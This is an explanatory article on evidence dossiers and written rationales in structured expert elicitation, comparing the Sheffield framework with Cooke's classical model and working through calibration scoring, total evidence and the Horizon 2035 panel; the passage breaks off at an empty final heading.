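# Evidence dossiers and written rationales in structured expert elicitation

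## What are evidence dossiers and written rationales, and why keep them?

Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for turning what experts know about an uncertain number or event into probabilities. Governments and companies use it when data are missing or insufficient to answer a question, such as how many very old people will need long-term care in twenty years or how fast a bacterium will become resistant to an antibiotic. An evidence dossier is a summary of the relevant evidence that every expert on a panel receives. A written rationale is an expert's stated reasons for a particular judgement. Later readers can use the two together to learn what evidence the experts were given and how they reached their judgements from it.

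In July 2014 five experts met for a day to judge how common long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease would be in 2035 among people aged 85 and over. The meeting was part of Horizon 2035, a planning project for the UK Department of Health. The panel agreed on a probability of 0.2 that the percentage change in the rate of such conditions would exceed 4%, although only one of the experts had privately put that probability below 0.25. O'Hagan (2019), who ran the session, describes it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, with some details altered to make his points clearer. He says the panel faced the question of why it had settled on 0.2 and had reasons for keeping that figure, but nobody wrote the reasons down. He concedes that a reader "will rightly wonder" whether the judgement is defensible.

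That reader can at least compare the individual judgements with the group's. Someone who sees only a headline figure, such as 10%, can't make that comparison, and also can't tell what the experts had read or why they chose 10% over 5% or 20%.

### From the question to the report

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, divide the work among a decision maker, who needs the answer; an analyst, who designs the exercise and analyses the results; a facilitator, who runs the sessions and gives no judgements; and the experts. One person can hold several of these roles, though Hanea and colleagues prefer the analyst and facilitator to have no stake in the decision. They also want at least one specialist among the organisers, who helps to word the questions but does not answer them.

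Work starts with a precise definition of the quantity of interest, the number or event that the experts will judge. If the definition is loose, two experts can answer different questions without noticing. Defining the quantity can also reduce how much the experts have to judge. The Department of Health wanted the number of long-term conditions among the over-85s in 2035. O'Hagan's team wrote that number as a product of the rate per thousand people in 2012, the change in that rate, and the size of the age group in 2035. Good data existed for the 2012 rate, and population projections existed for the age group, so the experts had to judge only the change in the rate.

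The organisers then recruit a panel, usually of four to ten people, gather the evidence, and train the experts on practice questions. Next, each expert gives initial judgements in private, which keeps junior people from copying senior ones. These judgements are commonly quantiles, which are values that the expert thinks the quantity will fall below with a stated probability, such as 5%, 50% or 95%. Depending on the protocol, the experts may then discuss their differences and revise their judgements, or they may never learn what the others thought.

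Most clients want one answer from the panel, and there are two ways of getting it. Mathematical aggregation applies a formula. In its simplest form the combined probability is a weighted average,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights turn judgements of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.3. The analyst can instead give more weight to experts who did well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Behavioural aggregation leaves the combining to the experts, who talk until they can put their names to a joint judgement. Talk lets them pool what they know. It also gives the loudest person an opening, and the search for agreement can itself make a group too sure of its answer. A formula escapes those hazards, but if the experts never meet, they lose the chance to correct one another. Hanea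 and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to say which of the main protocols does best.

Much of this procedure exists because psychologists have found systematic errors in how people judge quantities. Availability bias is the tendency to judge an event more probable because examples of it come easily to mind. Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little from it. Overconfidence, in this field, means giving ranges so narrow that the truth falls outside them more often than the expert's stated probabilities imply.

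O'Hagan demonstrated anchoring with people who took his training courses. He asked them two questions in random order: the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people got each order, and those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. The participants were not a random sample, but the same pattern appeared in nearly all of ten courses. O'Hagan also reports studies of overconfidence in which as few as 65% of the ranges that people called 95% certain contained the true value. He suspects this is partly because researchers pick surprising facts to ask about.

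The dossier counters availability bias. Experts remember recent findings and their own work best, and reading the dossier reminds them of the rest. It does not obviously reduce overconfidence, and a table of past figures could well anchor their estimates.

### Four records that are easy to confuse

When a study claims to have documented its experts' reasoning, the claim may refer to any of four different things.

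The evidence dossier is prepared before the experts make their judgements. In the procedure O'Hagan describes, the client's side does the initial research for a draft, the experts read it and send in whatever they think is missing, and everyone works from the final version. Because all the experts use the same dossier, it cannot by itself explain why two of them disagree.

An individual rationale records why one expert gave a particular number, such as a middle value of 3% when a colleague gave 1%. Hanea and colleagues write as if all protocols collect rationales in private along with the first judgements. In O'Hagan's account of the Sheffield method, however, the experts write down their numbers in private and explain them aloud once everyone's numbers have been shown. Collecting the rationales in private makes it easier to find out later what a particular expert was thinking.

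The note of the group's discussion is a summary that the facilitator writes and the experts accept as fair. In the Sheffield method, it records what people said without naming them. Such a note preserves the arguments the group heard, but it may not show which arguments influenced which experts, or by how much.

The final report comes last and is the only one of these documents that most people outside the project will see. It gives the combined probability or distribution, plus as much of the other material as its writers choose to include, which is often little. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the British body that appraises new medicines. Twenty-three of the submissions used experts' judgements, structured or not,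 to inform a total of 173 parameters. Only four of the appraisals gave specific detail about the method, such as a questionnaire or a transcript.

The Horizon 2035 panel had a dossier and a note of its discussion, but neither contained the reason for one group judgement, which the experts gave when someone challenged them after the main discussion had closed. A study can therefore keep extensive records and still omit a reason that readers need.

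### What a probability is conditional on

A more basic reason to keep the evidence with the number is that some probabilities are defined only relative to evidence. In *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1955) separated two meanings of "probability". One is the frequency of an outcome in a long series. The other, inductive probability, is the support that a body of evidence gives to a hypothesis. It is usually written P(H|E), the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E. Carnap took a probability of 3/5 for H on evidence E to mean that someone who has E, and no other relevant knowledge, would be unreasonable to bet on H at odds higher than 3 to 2. If speakers give an inductive probability without mentioning evidence, we have to take them to mean all the relevant information they have.

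In Carnap's example, three observers judge the probability that a die will land on the ace. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube and gives a probability of 1/6. The second also knows that the die is heavily loaded, but not which face the load favours, and so again gives 1/6. The third knows that the load favours the ace and gives a higher probability.

The first two observers give the same probability, but they should respond differently to new evidence. If the load gives the favoured face a probability of 1/2 and each other face 1/10, and the next throw shows an ace, the second observer should raise the probability of another ace from 1/6 to 0.30. Someone who said 1/6 because they were confident the die was fair should not change their estimate. Two panels that both publish "10%" could differ in the same way, and readers could not tell from the figures. Readers also could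 not tell whether an estimate already reflects last month's news without knowing the evidence cut-off, the date after which no new evidence could have informed the judgement.

Under Carnap's requirement of total evidence, E should include all the relevant evidence available to the person judging the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* traces the requirement to his 1950 book and notes that he counted it among the methods of applying inductive logic. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, gives the example of a place where rain falls on 20% of days, but on 95% of days after the barometer has dropped. Both P(rain) = 0.20 and P(rain|barometer dropped) = 0.95 are correct, but someone who has seen the barometer drop and still announces 20% has violated the requirement. If an elicited probability is published without its E, readers cannot tell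 what it is conditional on or whether the panel met the requirement.

Even if both numbers are correct, more evidence is preferable because it can lead to better decisions. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good offered a proof that, for any set of actions and any values placed on the outcomes, evidence that costs nothing cannot lower the expected value of acting on it. Schurz illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. At a 20% chance of rain, carrying it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it is better to leave it at home. After a drop in the barometer, the expected value is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, so it is better to carry it. Without a drop, the chance of rain is 15% and the expected value is −0.4, so it is again better to leave it. A person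 who consults the barometer therefore does as well as before on most days and better on days when it drops. (The figures imply a drop on one day in sixteen, so consulting the barometer is worth 2.8/16, or 0.175, a day.) Experts' time does cost something, so the compilers of a dossier have a reason to stop adding evidence at some point.

Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, distrusted the requirement. He noted that people estimate probabilities all the time, from weather forecasts to catching a ball, without listing their evidence, and that it might be impossible to list all the evidence about a person one knows well. This seems right, and it limits what a dossier can do. An expert's evidence consists of the dossier, D, and everything else the expert knows, K, so the judgement is P(H|D, K). Publishing D shows readers only part of that evidence. In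 a rationale, the expert identifies the parts of K that they believe made a difference, though they may be wrong about that.

It also matters whether D and K together determine the probability. Carnap thought that logic and calculation can determine it once the hypothesis and evidence are given. On that view, two experts who share all their evidence and still disagree must have reasoned by different rules, or one of them has made a mistake. Elicitation practice mostly treats a probability as a personal degree of belief, which can differ between reasonable people even on the same evidence. Anyone who holds this second view needs the rationale as well as the dossier, because the evidence alone will not explain an expert's probability.

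Combining the experts' judgements complicates matters further. O'Hagan asks of every pooled result whose probability it is. A weighted average is not the belief of anyone on the panel, so it has no single body of evidence behind it. In the Sheffield method, the experts try to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their individual judgements and hearing them argue. O'Hagan, who helped to develop the method, thinks this gives a better answer to his question. If we accept that answer, the discussion becomes part of E, and any reason that nobody wrote down is missing from the record of the evidence.

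### Where the protocols came from

Formal elicitation developed largely around nuclear safety. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for their frequency to be estimated from past cases alone, so the American risk studies of the 1970s and 1980s relied on engineers' judgement for many of their inputs. Over the same years the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed, most famously in a 1974 paper, how easily such judgements go wrong. Roger Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) described what he called the classical model, which scores experts on seed questions and weights them accordingly. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) followed in 2008 as a package of forms and guidance for running a panel that works towards a joint judgement. In 2014 the European Food Safety Authority recommended both, along with a version of Delphi, an older method in which experts revise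 their answers over several anonymous rounds. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") appeared in papers from 2016 to 2018. Experts discuss their first estimates and revise them individually, and a formula then combines the revised estimates.

By 2021, Hanea and colleagues had counted more than a hundred commissioned applications of the classical model, SHELF and IDEA. Experts are supposed to review the evidence in all three protocols, but according to O'Hagan, protocols other than SHELF put less emphasis on formally preparing a dossier.

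## What does the Sheffield framework ask for?

SHELF, now in its fourth version, includes forms, guidance, slides and software. The facilitator leads the panel through the forms, which become the record of the meeting once completed. One form covers the whole session and lists the participants, their expertise, their conflicts of interest and the training they received. The panel also completes a separate form, the elicitation record, for each quantity of interest.

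Two accounts by the framework's developers describe a workshop in detail. O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* follows the Horizon 2035 panel through the forms. *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adapts the workshop to a common problem in judging new medicines. A cancer trial often ends while many patients are still alive. Several statistical models may fit the trial data well but predict very different survival years later, which can change whether the drug looks worth its price. The experts therefore judge S(T), the proportion of patients still alive at a time T after the data end. The 2025 report is Technical Support Document 26 from the Decision Support Unit, which NICE commissions for research and training, and it is advice rather than formal NICE guidance.

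### The evidence dossier

For survival questions the organisers can start from the University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template*, which has six sections:

1. An overview describes the disease, the patients, the treatment and the main trial, and explains what the judgements are for.
2. The quantities of interest have a section of their own, with a full definition of each.
3. An evidence summary covers everything in the dossier, including the appendices.
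4. The survival data from the main trial follow.
5. Supporting evidence comes in two parts: other trials of the treatment, and external evidence such as long-term studies without randomisation.
6. Appendices hold the details of the main trial, such as who was eligible and how many patients switched treatments, and background reading on how the treatment works.

For the survival data, Oakley and colleagues want a plot of the proportion alive over time, with its margin of error and the number of patients still under observation. They also want death rates for people of the same age and sex in the general population. They exclude any model's projection of the curve beyond the trial, because the experts might anchor on it.

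Compilers may use up to five bullet points to describe each supporting trial's design, patients and key results. They can add a figure, and they send the experts the full publications separately. The limit makes sense for a document that people consult while deciding on a number. However, the bullet points may omit a weakness in a trial, and then only an expert who opens the paper will see it.

Before the workshop, the experts review a draft of the dossier against a checklist. They check whether the definitions are clear and the evidence is easy to follow, and they note any key studies that are missing. The organisers then update the dossier if they think the additions are relevant.

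According to the template's note to experts, the aim is to minimise availability bias by ensuring that everyone has the same evidence. Sharing the evidence can't be enough on its own, since experts with identical dossiers can still each remember their own study best. The evidence also has to be fresh in their minds. O'Hagan's panel went through its dossier in the morning, then reviewed the relevant data again before judging each quantity.

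The template has a place for each trial's data cut-off but not for the date the compilers stopped looking for evidence. A later reader who wants that date has to use the date of the workshop instead.

### Training and private judgements

Most experts have never had to express their uncertainty as a set of probabilities, so the workshop starts with training and a practice question. For survival panels, Oakley and colleagues recommend practising on a real survival curve with its later years hidden, so that the experts can compare their answers with what happened. SHELF includes an exercise of this kind, using synthetic data modelled on a study of smoking cessation and cancer survival. Background and training take about two hours.

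Each expert then writes down five numbers in private, which takes about fifteen minutes per quantity. The first two are a lower and an upper plausible limit, L and U. To test U, the expert imagines hearing that someone has measured the true value and found it just above U. U is high enough if the expert would suspect a mistake in the measurement; otherwise, the expert should raise it. The third number is the median, M, which the expert thinks the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below. The last two are the lower and upper quartiles, Q1 and Q3, which divide the ranges on either side of M to give four intervals that the expert should consider equally probable. The facilitator can check this by asking which interval the expert would rather bet on. An expert with a clear favourite needs to adjust the numbers.

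Starting with the limits makes people consider the whole range before they settle on a central value, which helps against overconfidence. SHELF uses the quartiles, not the limits, to describe how uncertain an expert is. A small experiment by O'Hagan supports this choice. He asked people on a training course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow, a trip that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. The answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. People seem to read both requests as "very likely", so an expert's 95% interval may not represent a 95% probability.

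The two accounts differ on how private this stage is. In O'Hagan's version, the facilitator tells everyone the lowest L and the highest U on the panel and invites them to widen their own limits before they go on to medians. Oakley and colleagues have the experts finish all five numbers before sharing any of them. This keeps the first judgements fully independent, but an expert whose range is too narrow gets no early warning.

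### Sharing and discussion

The facilitator now shows everyone's numbers side by side. Oakley and colleagues give a made-up example with three experts, who are judging the percentage of patients alive at time T:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper plausible limit (U) | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Upper quartile (Q3) | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Median (M) | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Lower quartile (Q1) | 8% | 10% | 10% |
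| Lower plausible limit (L) | 0% | 8% | 7% |

The medians are close, and Oakley and colleagues would not spend time on them, because an expert who wrote 10% may be unable to explain why it was not 13%. They suggest looking for cases where one expert's upper quartile lies above another's upper limit, or one expert's lower quartile lies below another's lower limit. In the table, C gives a 25% probability that survival exceeds 20%, while B has ruled out anything above 15%. No pair meets the test at the lower end. The facilitator would therefore ask B to defend the 15%, let C reply and bring in A. B may be relying on an assumption or a study that the others think doesn't apply.

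Experts explain their numbers by citing evidence in the dossier where they can. The facilitator draws out quiet members, cuts short those who repeat themselves, and tries to weigh arguments by their strength rather than by how many people make them. The facilitator also periodically sums up the main points of agreement and disagreement, often on a whiteboard, and these summaries go into the record.

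### The rational impartial observer

Experts still hold different beliefs after even a good discussion. SHELF requires them to agree only on what a rational impartial observer (RIO) would believe, knowing both the dossier and the discussion. RIO would give more weight to better-supported views, without siding wholly with any one expert. An expert who still believes that 20% of patients will survive can accept that RIO would settle on a lower figure. If the panel remains divided, RIO should be more uncertain, so the group's distribution should be wider.

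The facilitator usually changes the form of the question at this point, because a panel asked for RIO's median would probably haggle over a figure somewhere between its members' own. The facilitator picks three values of the quantity and asks for RIO's probability that the truth lies above or below each. The facilitator chooses the lowest value expecting a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 that the truth lies below it, and the highest expecting about the same probability that the truth lies above it. For the middle value, the facilitator aims for a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, because 0.5 is too easy an answer.

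Software then fits a curve to the three probabilities, and the facilitator tells the experts what it implies. For instance, RIO should be willing to rule out values below the 1% quantile but not values below the 10% quantile. If the experts object, they revise the probabilities or try another curve. If the experts had no real disagreement to begin with, Oakley and colleagues allow the panel to use a weighted average of the individual distributions instead.

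An obvious worry is that the experts are judging how persuasive their own arguments were. O'Hagan replies that nobody is better placed to do it, and reports that no panel of his has ever failed to agree on RIO's view. That record shows that panels can reach agreement this way, but they could agree just as readily on a poor answer. The facilitator guards against this by challenging the group's figures on RIO's behalf. If the group's distribution is much narrower than the spread of the private judgements, and nothing in the discussion explains why, the discussion may have made the panel overconfident.

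### Judgements about hazards

Technical Support Document 26 adds a discussion of what could change the patients' hazard after the trial ends. The hazard is the risk of dying in a given period for someone alive at its start. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are alive after one year. If 25 are alive after two years, half of those at risk died each year, so the hazard is constant. If none are alive after two years, 50 people died each year and the survival curve is a straight line, but the hazard rose from 50% to 100%. Experts who look only at the survival curve can easily mistake that straight line for a constant hazard.

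The discussion comes after the private judgements but before the experts see one another's numbers. The facilitator asks first what might raise the hazard and then what might lower it, using a checklist that covers the patients' characteristics, the course of the disease and how the treatment works. For example, the hazard might rise because a drug's effect wears off, or fall because the patients who survive the trial are the healthier ones. The experts then say whether they expect a net rise or fall, or that either is possible. Disagreements go on the record, and nobody tries to settle them.

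An optional test checks these opinions against the numbers. If the hazard stays at a constant rate λ from some time t* near the end of the trial, then

S(T) = S(t*) × e^(−λ(T − t*)).

If 40% of patients are alive at t* and half of the survivors die each year under a constant hazard, 20% will be alive after one year and 10% after two. Since the trial gives only estimates of S(t*) and λ, the calculation produces a range, and in the made-up example the 95% range is 6% to 21%. Expert A's lower limit of 0% is well below this range, so A should believe that the hazard could rise. C's upper limit of 30% makes sense only if C thinks the hazard could fall. B learns nothing from the test because B's limits both lie within the 95% range, where either a constant or a changing hazard could produce the values.

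These opinions also help to choose the statistical model. Analysts discard any model whose hazard changes over time in a way the experts consider wrong, and then any whose estimate of S(T) has little or no overlap with the panel's distribution. The experts' reasons therefore affect the result separately from their probabilities. Oakley and colleagues found six studies of structured elicitation for long-term survival in the wider literature, and the investigators do not seem to have discussed the hazard with the experts in any of them.

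The same document warns against using evidence twice. If experts have seen the trial data, D, their judgement of S(T) is already a probability given D. An analyst who then treats that judgement as a prior and updates it with D by Bayes' theorem counts the trial twice and ends up too certain. To avoid this, the analyst has to know what evidence the experts had seen.

### What goes into the elicitation record

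SHELF's current form for survival questions is *Eliciting a Distribution for an Extrapolated Survival Proportion*, which is still labelled "draft". The form has headings and empty boxes. O'Hagan's example and the protocol of Oakley and colleagues indicate what goes in each box.

| Field | What the facilitator writes there |
|---|---|
| Elicitation title, workshop, date | Details that identify the session |
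| Quantity | A short name for the quantity of interest |
| Anonymity | How the record conceals who said what |
| Start time, end time | When work on this quantity began and finished |
| Definition | The exact wording that all the experts accepted |
| Evidence | The data in the dossier that bear most on this quantity |
| Plausible range | The experts' lower and upper limits |
| Individual elicitation | The method, the experts' private numbers and the facilitator's challenges to them |
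| Qualitative discussion of hazard | Factors that could raise or lower the hazard, with any disagreements |
| Presentation of individual judgements | How the private numbers compared when the panel saw them |
| Scenario testing | Results of the constant-hazard test, if the panel used it |
| Revision of individual judgements | Changes that experts made after the hazard discussion, the test or a look at the other numbers |
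| Group discussion | The summaries that the experts confirmed as fair |
| Group plausible range | The limits for the group's judgement |
| Group elicitation | RIO's probabilities and the facilitator's challenges to them |
| Fitting and feedback | The curves the panel tried and its reactions to them |
| Chosen distribution | The final result |
| Discussion, attachments | Closing comments and accompanying files |

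SHELF mainly records the group's discussion. The form has no field for each expert's own reasons, so they are recorded only to the extent that the facilitator's summary includes them. Oakley and colleagues state that comments on the hazard need not come from each expert, as long as everyone contributes. The form lists the private numbers under letters, and a facilitator could list arguments under the same letters without naming anyone, but SHELF doesn't require it. Someone reading the record of the made-up panel would see that B had ruled out survival above 15%, and might find three arguments for low survival in the notes, but couldn't tell which was B's.

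One appraisal in the review by Oakley and colleagues used a different protocol. For a submission to NICE on pembrolizumab, a drug for Hodgkin lymphoma, experts answered a remote survey and typed their reasons into a free-text box. The company put those reasons in an appendix. The experts later discussed the pooled result but could not change their judgements afterwards. Oakley and colleagues prefer meetings partly because written justifications in surveys tend to be terse and leave little room for debate. But experts at a meeting could also write a sentence or two each before the numbers go up on the screen.

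After the workshop, the experts receive the record for approval. Oakley and colleagues also recommend that the published report include the individual and group judgements, a full description of the data in the dossier, and the experts' names, expertise and conflicts of interest. The names should stay separate from the judgements and comments.

### The Horizon 2035 panel

O'Hagan's panel consisted of a statistician who modelled chronic disease, a director of public health, an officer for the allied health professions, a health policy analyst and an epidemiologist. They estimated X, the percentage change in the rate of long-term conditions, assuming "business as now". The workshop figures hold only under that assumption, and the same experts received a questionnaire about other scenarios a few days later.

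Training, a practice question and the dossier filled the morning, and the record for X starts at 14:15. The experts used the quartile method, and their first judgements differed widely. They had to explain those differences in the discussion, referring to the dossier where possible. O'Hagan was able to close the discussion fairly quickly. He then asked for RIO's probabilities at three values of X, and one answer was the 0.2 probability of an increase of more than 4%.

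The private judgements of four of the five experts implied a probability of 0.25 or more. An equally weighted average of all five would therefore have been at least 0.2, and exactly 0.2 only if those four were all at 0.25 and the fifth at zero. So the group's answer of 0.2 was almost certainly lower than a simple average. Perhaps the expert with the low figure had the best argument, or perhaps several people changed their minds. Either would be a legitimate reason for RIO to say 0.2, but a reader can't tell which it was without the experts' answer in the record.

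The panel's choice of a curve is easier to follow. The experts rejected the first one, a Student-t distribution, because it was symmetrical and their judgements were not. They accepted a lognormal curve shifted to start at −2%. O'Hagan pointed out that this curve gave no probability to a fall of more than 2%, but the experts thought RIO could ignore that possibility. O'Hagan published the full record with the article, and it has more detail on how they reached the decision.

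## What does Cooke's classical model ask for?

A SHELF panel can agree on a poor answer, and the workshop doesn't test whether its experts' probabilities tend to be right. Roger Cooke, interviewed in *Building on Foundations* (2021), asks why users of the Sheffield method don't check their results against observations. His own method, the classical model, starts with such a check, using the experts' answers to seed questions to set their weights. The experts usually meet for training and to discuss the issues, but they give their judgements one at a time and don't have to agree.

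The fullest instructions come from Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, which they wrote for the European Commission after a decade of work on nuclear accidents. They base the method on four principles:

- Scrutability: competent reviewers can examine all the data, including names and judgements, and reproduce the results.
- Empirical control: the analyst tests the experts' numbers against observations.
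- Neutrality: the method gives experts no reason to state anything but their true beliefs.
- Fairness: nobody prejudges the experts before scoring their answers.

Cooke regards these as necessary conditions for what he calls rational consensus. The parties commit to the method before they know the result. They don't have to adopt the result as their own belief, but anyone who later rejects it must show that the method violated one of the conditions or that a further condition was missing.

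O'Hagan asks whose probability a pooled result represents. *Building on Foundations* answers that it is the probability of any rational person who happens to hold the same one, though there may be no such person.

### Scoring the experts

For each question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

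Once the analyst knows the true answers to N seed questions, they work out what share of those answers fell in each of the expert's intervals. Call these shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The closer s is to p, the better the expert's probabilities match reality. Cooke measures the gap by the relative information of s with respect to p,

I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where an empty interval adds nothing. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent, 2N·I(s,p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, which is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were right would show a gap at least this large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

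Suppose the answers to ten seed questions fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 across the four intervals. Then

I(s,p) = 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.5545 − 0.2433 = 0.3112,

so 2N·I(s,p) = 20 × 0.3112 = 6.22, and the calibration score is about 0.10. This expert should have seen about one answer in ten fall outside the 5% to 95% range, but four did. The same calculation for other splits gives:

| Seed answers in the four intervals | 2N·I(s,p) | Calibration score |
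|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

The first row is the best possible result with ten questions, since the number of answers in each interval must be a whole number. Scores also depend on the number of questions. If the answers to 20 seed questions fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 across the intervals, the proportions are the same as in the worked example, but the score drops to 0.006 because chance is a less plausible explanation. Analysts therefore adjust N to the same value before they compare scores from different panels.

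Calibration alone would reward some useless answers. An expert who gives enormous ranges that contain every true value could still get a calibration score of 0.55 on ten questions. The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. In the simplest version, the analyst then compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over that extended range. If it runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 have an information score of 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. Cooke and Goossens report that on a typical panel of five experts with 20 seeds, calibration scores vary over four orders of magnitude and information scores seldom by more than a factor of three. Narrow ranges therefore can't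 make up for bad calibration.

An expert's weight, before the analyst scales the weights to add up to 1, is

w = calibration × information, if calibration is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

An expert with a calibration score of 0.10 and an information score of 1.15 has an unscaled weight of 0.115, the product of the two. A colleague with scores of 0.83 and 0.55 has an unscaled weight of about 0.46. Scaled to sum to 1, their weights are 0.20 and 0.80. If the calibration cut-off α is between 0.10 and 0.83, the colleague gets all the weight. The analyst tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one whose combined distribution scores best on the seed questions.

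The formula satisfies neutrality, at least in the long run, because experts can expect the most weight if they state what they really believe. Some plausible scoring rules lack this property. Suppose an expert believes that three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. Their expected score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 if they report those beliefs, but 0.5 if they claim to be certain of the first outcome.

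The cut-off can leave very few experts with any influence. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 panels, and in 15 of them a single expert received all the weight. Cooke (2016) says in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that the unweighted experts are not "rejected", because a smaller group already captures their input. They also let the analyst test how much the result depends on any one person. This may be fair for their numbers, but an expert with zero weight could have thought of an argument that the others missed, and a reader would find it only in that expert's rationale.

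### Do seed questions test the right thing?

A good score on seed questions is useful only if it predicts performance on the questions of interest. Cooke and Goossens want at least ten seed questions for each subfield, and they prefer predictions in the expert's own field. Questions from a neighbouring field are acceptable if the expert could make an educated guess. They advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Wrocław. In one experiment, experienced teachers at a technical college had better calibration and information scores than their students on technical questions, but not on general ones. This suggests that seed questions must draw on relevant expertise. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge having no direct proof that performance on neighbouring questions predicts performance on the questions of interest.

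Good seed questions are hard to find because specialists tend to know the current experiments in their field. One solution is to use unpublished measurements. During the elicitation, the analyst should not reveal where the data came from, though later reviewers need to know. On a panel about space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit in particular years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated. Cooke and Goossens count that choice of seeds as a failure.

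In another panel from the same review, options traders estimated, at each day's close, the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. Their combined calibration score was 0.95, yet they predicted the price no better than a historical average. They knew how uncertain to be, which is valuable, but they had no useful information beyond the closing price. The calibration score also counts a near miss the same as a wild one. On a panel about office rents, equal weighting was much worse calibrated than performance weighting, but its medians were slightly closer to the true rents.

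In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke recounts how researchers have tested whether good performance persists by setting weights with some seed questions and scoring the result on the rest. R. T. Clemen removed one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which was not statistically significant. Cooke objects that removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of two or three, and that it tends to raise the weight of whoever did badly on that question, which biases the test against his method. Eggstaff and colleagues then tried every non-trivial split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 72%. Cooke puts the figure at 78% when the analyst sets the weights with 80% of the questions, and at 84% with the most recent studies included.

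These are good results, although the summary comes from the method's inventor. They also show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. Cooke usually replies to doubters by asking whether they would give equal weight to an accurate expert and a wildly overconfident one. Most people wouldn't, but that doesn't settle how much the weights should differ when the real questions are unlike the seeds.

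### What the experts receive and write

The first record is the case structure document. To write it, the analyst goes through the model that needs numbers and asks which values are uncertain, whether existing data could settle them, and what experiment would measure them if cost, time and ethics were no obstacle. The experts then estimate the outcome of that imaginary experiment. If the analyst decides not to use some historical data, Cooke and Goossens still want the data kept on file as a check on the experts' answers, along with the reasons for leaving them out.

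The document also specifies the conditions of the experiment. Anything else that could affect the outcome belongs to the "uncertainty set", and the experts have to allow for not knowing it. In one example, a condition is that cloud covers five-eighths of the sky. An expert asks whether the clouds are high or low, which greatly affects how much sunlight reaches the ground. The analyst replies that cloud height is in the uncertainty set, so the expert's range should reflect both possibilities and how probable each is.

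The elicitation document comes next, and the experts use it while giving their numbers. It contains the purpose of the study, the conditions for taking part, an explanation of quantiles and scoring, and the questions. Graphs, tables and other common reference material come last. One or two people with experience in the field try out both documents beforehand and say whether anything is unclear.

The common reference material is the nearest equivalent to SHELF's evidence dossier, but it requires much less of the organisers. Cooke and Goossens suggest including generally known data that an expert might like to consult, partly for convenience and partly because doing so often clarifies the questions. They don't ask the organisers to summarise all the relevant evidence or to invite the experts to fill gaps in a shared draft.

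The difference fits the way they choose a panel. They look for experts with different knowledge bases, such as publications, experimental data or computer models, and recommend a panel of about eight, with a minimum of four. After the training, an expert may consult sources, do calculations or run a computer model before answering. Much of the evidence behind each number is therefore the expert's own, and readers can learn about it only from the rationale.

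Expert elicitation studies used written rationales before they scored experts' performance. According to Cooke's history in *Building on Foundations*, a 1975 US reactor safety study published the experts' raw numbers, which revealed very large differences between experts. A second generation of studies catalogued the experts' rationales and weighted all experts equally. Cooke's approach, the third generation, added performance measurement.

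Cooke and Goossens call the rationales very valuable but recognise that they may be a considerable burden. They think the extra work is small for an expert who has already had to consult sources and do calculations. Experts should preferably bring at least a draft to the elicitation, a two- to three-hour session with two analysts, one trained in probability and the other in the subject. A draft lets the analysts ask about unclear steps during the session and helps the project meet its deadlines.

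The instructions include no template for a rationale, so one expert could describe every data source and calculation while another could write a paragraph about general experience. The final report has no set format either, because the level of detail depends on what the client requires. Cooke and Goossens say the rationales should be available to anyone, but by 2008 they were describing the experts' reasoning as "always recorded and sometimes published", so a reader may have to ask for it.

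### Names and numbers

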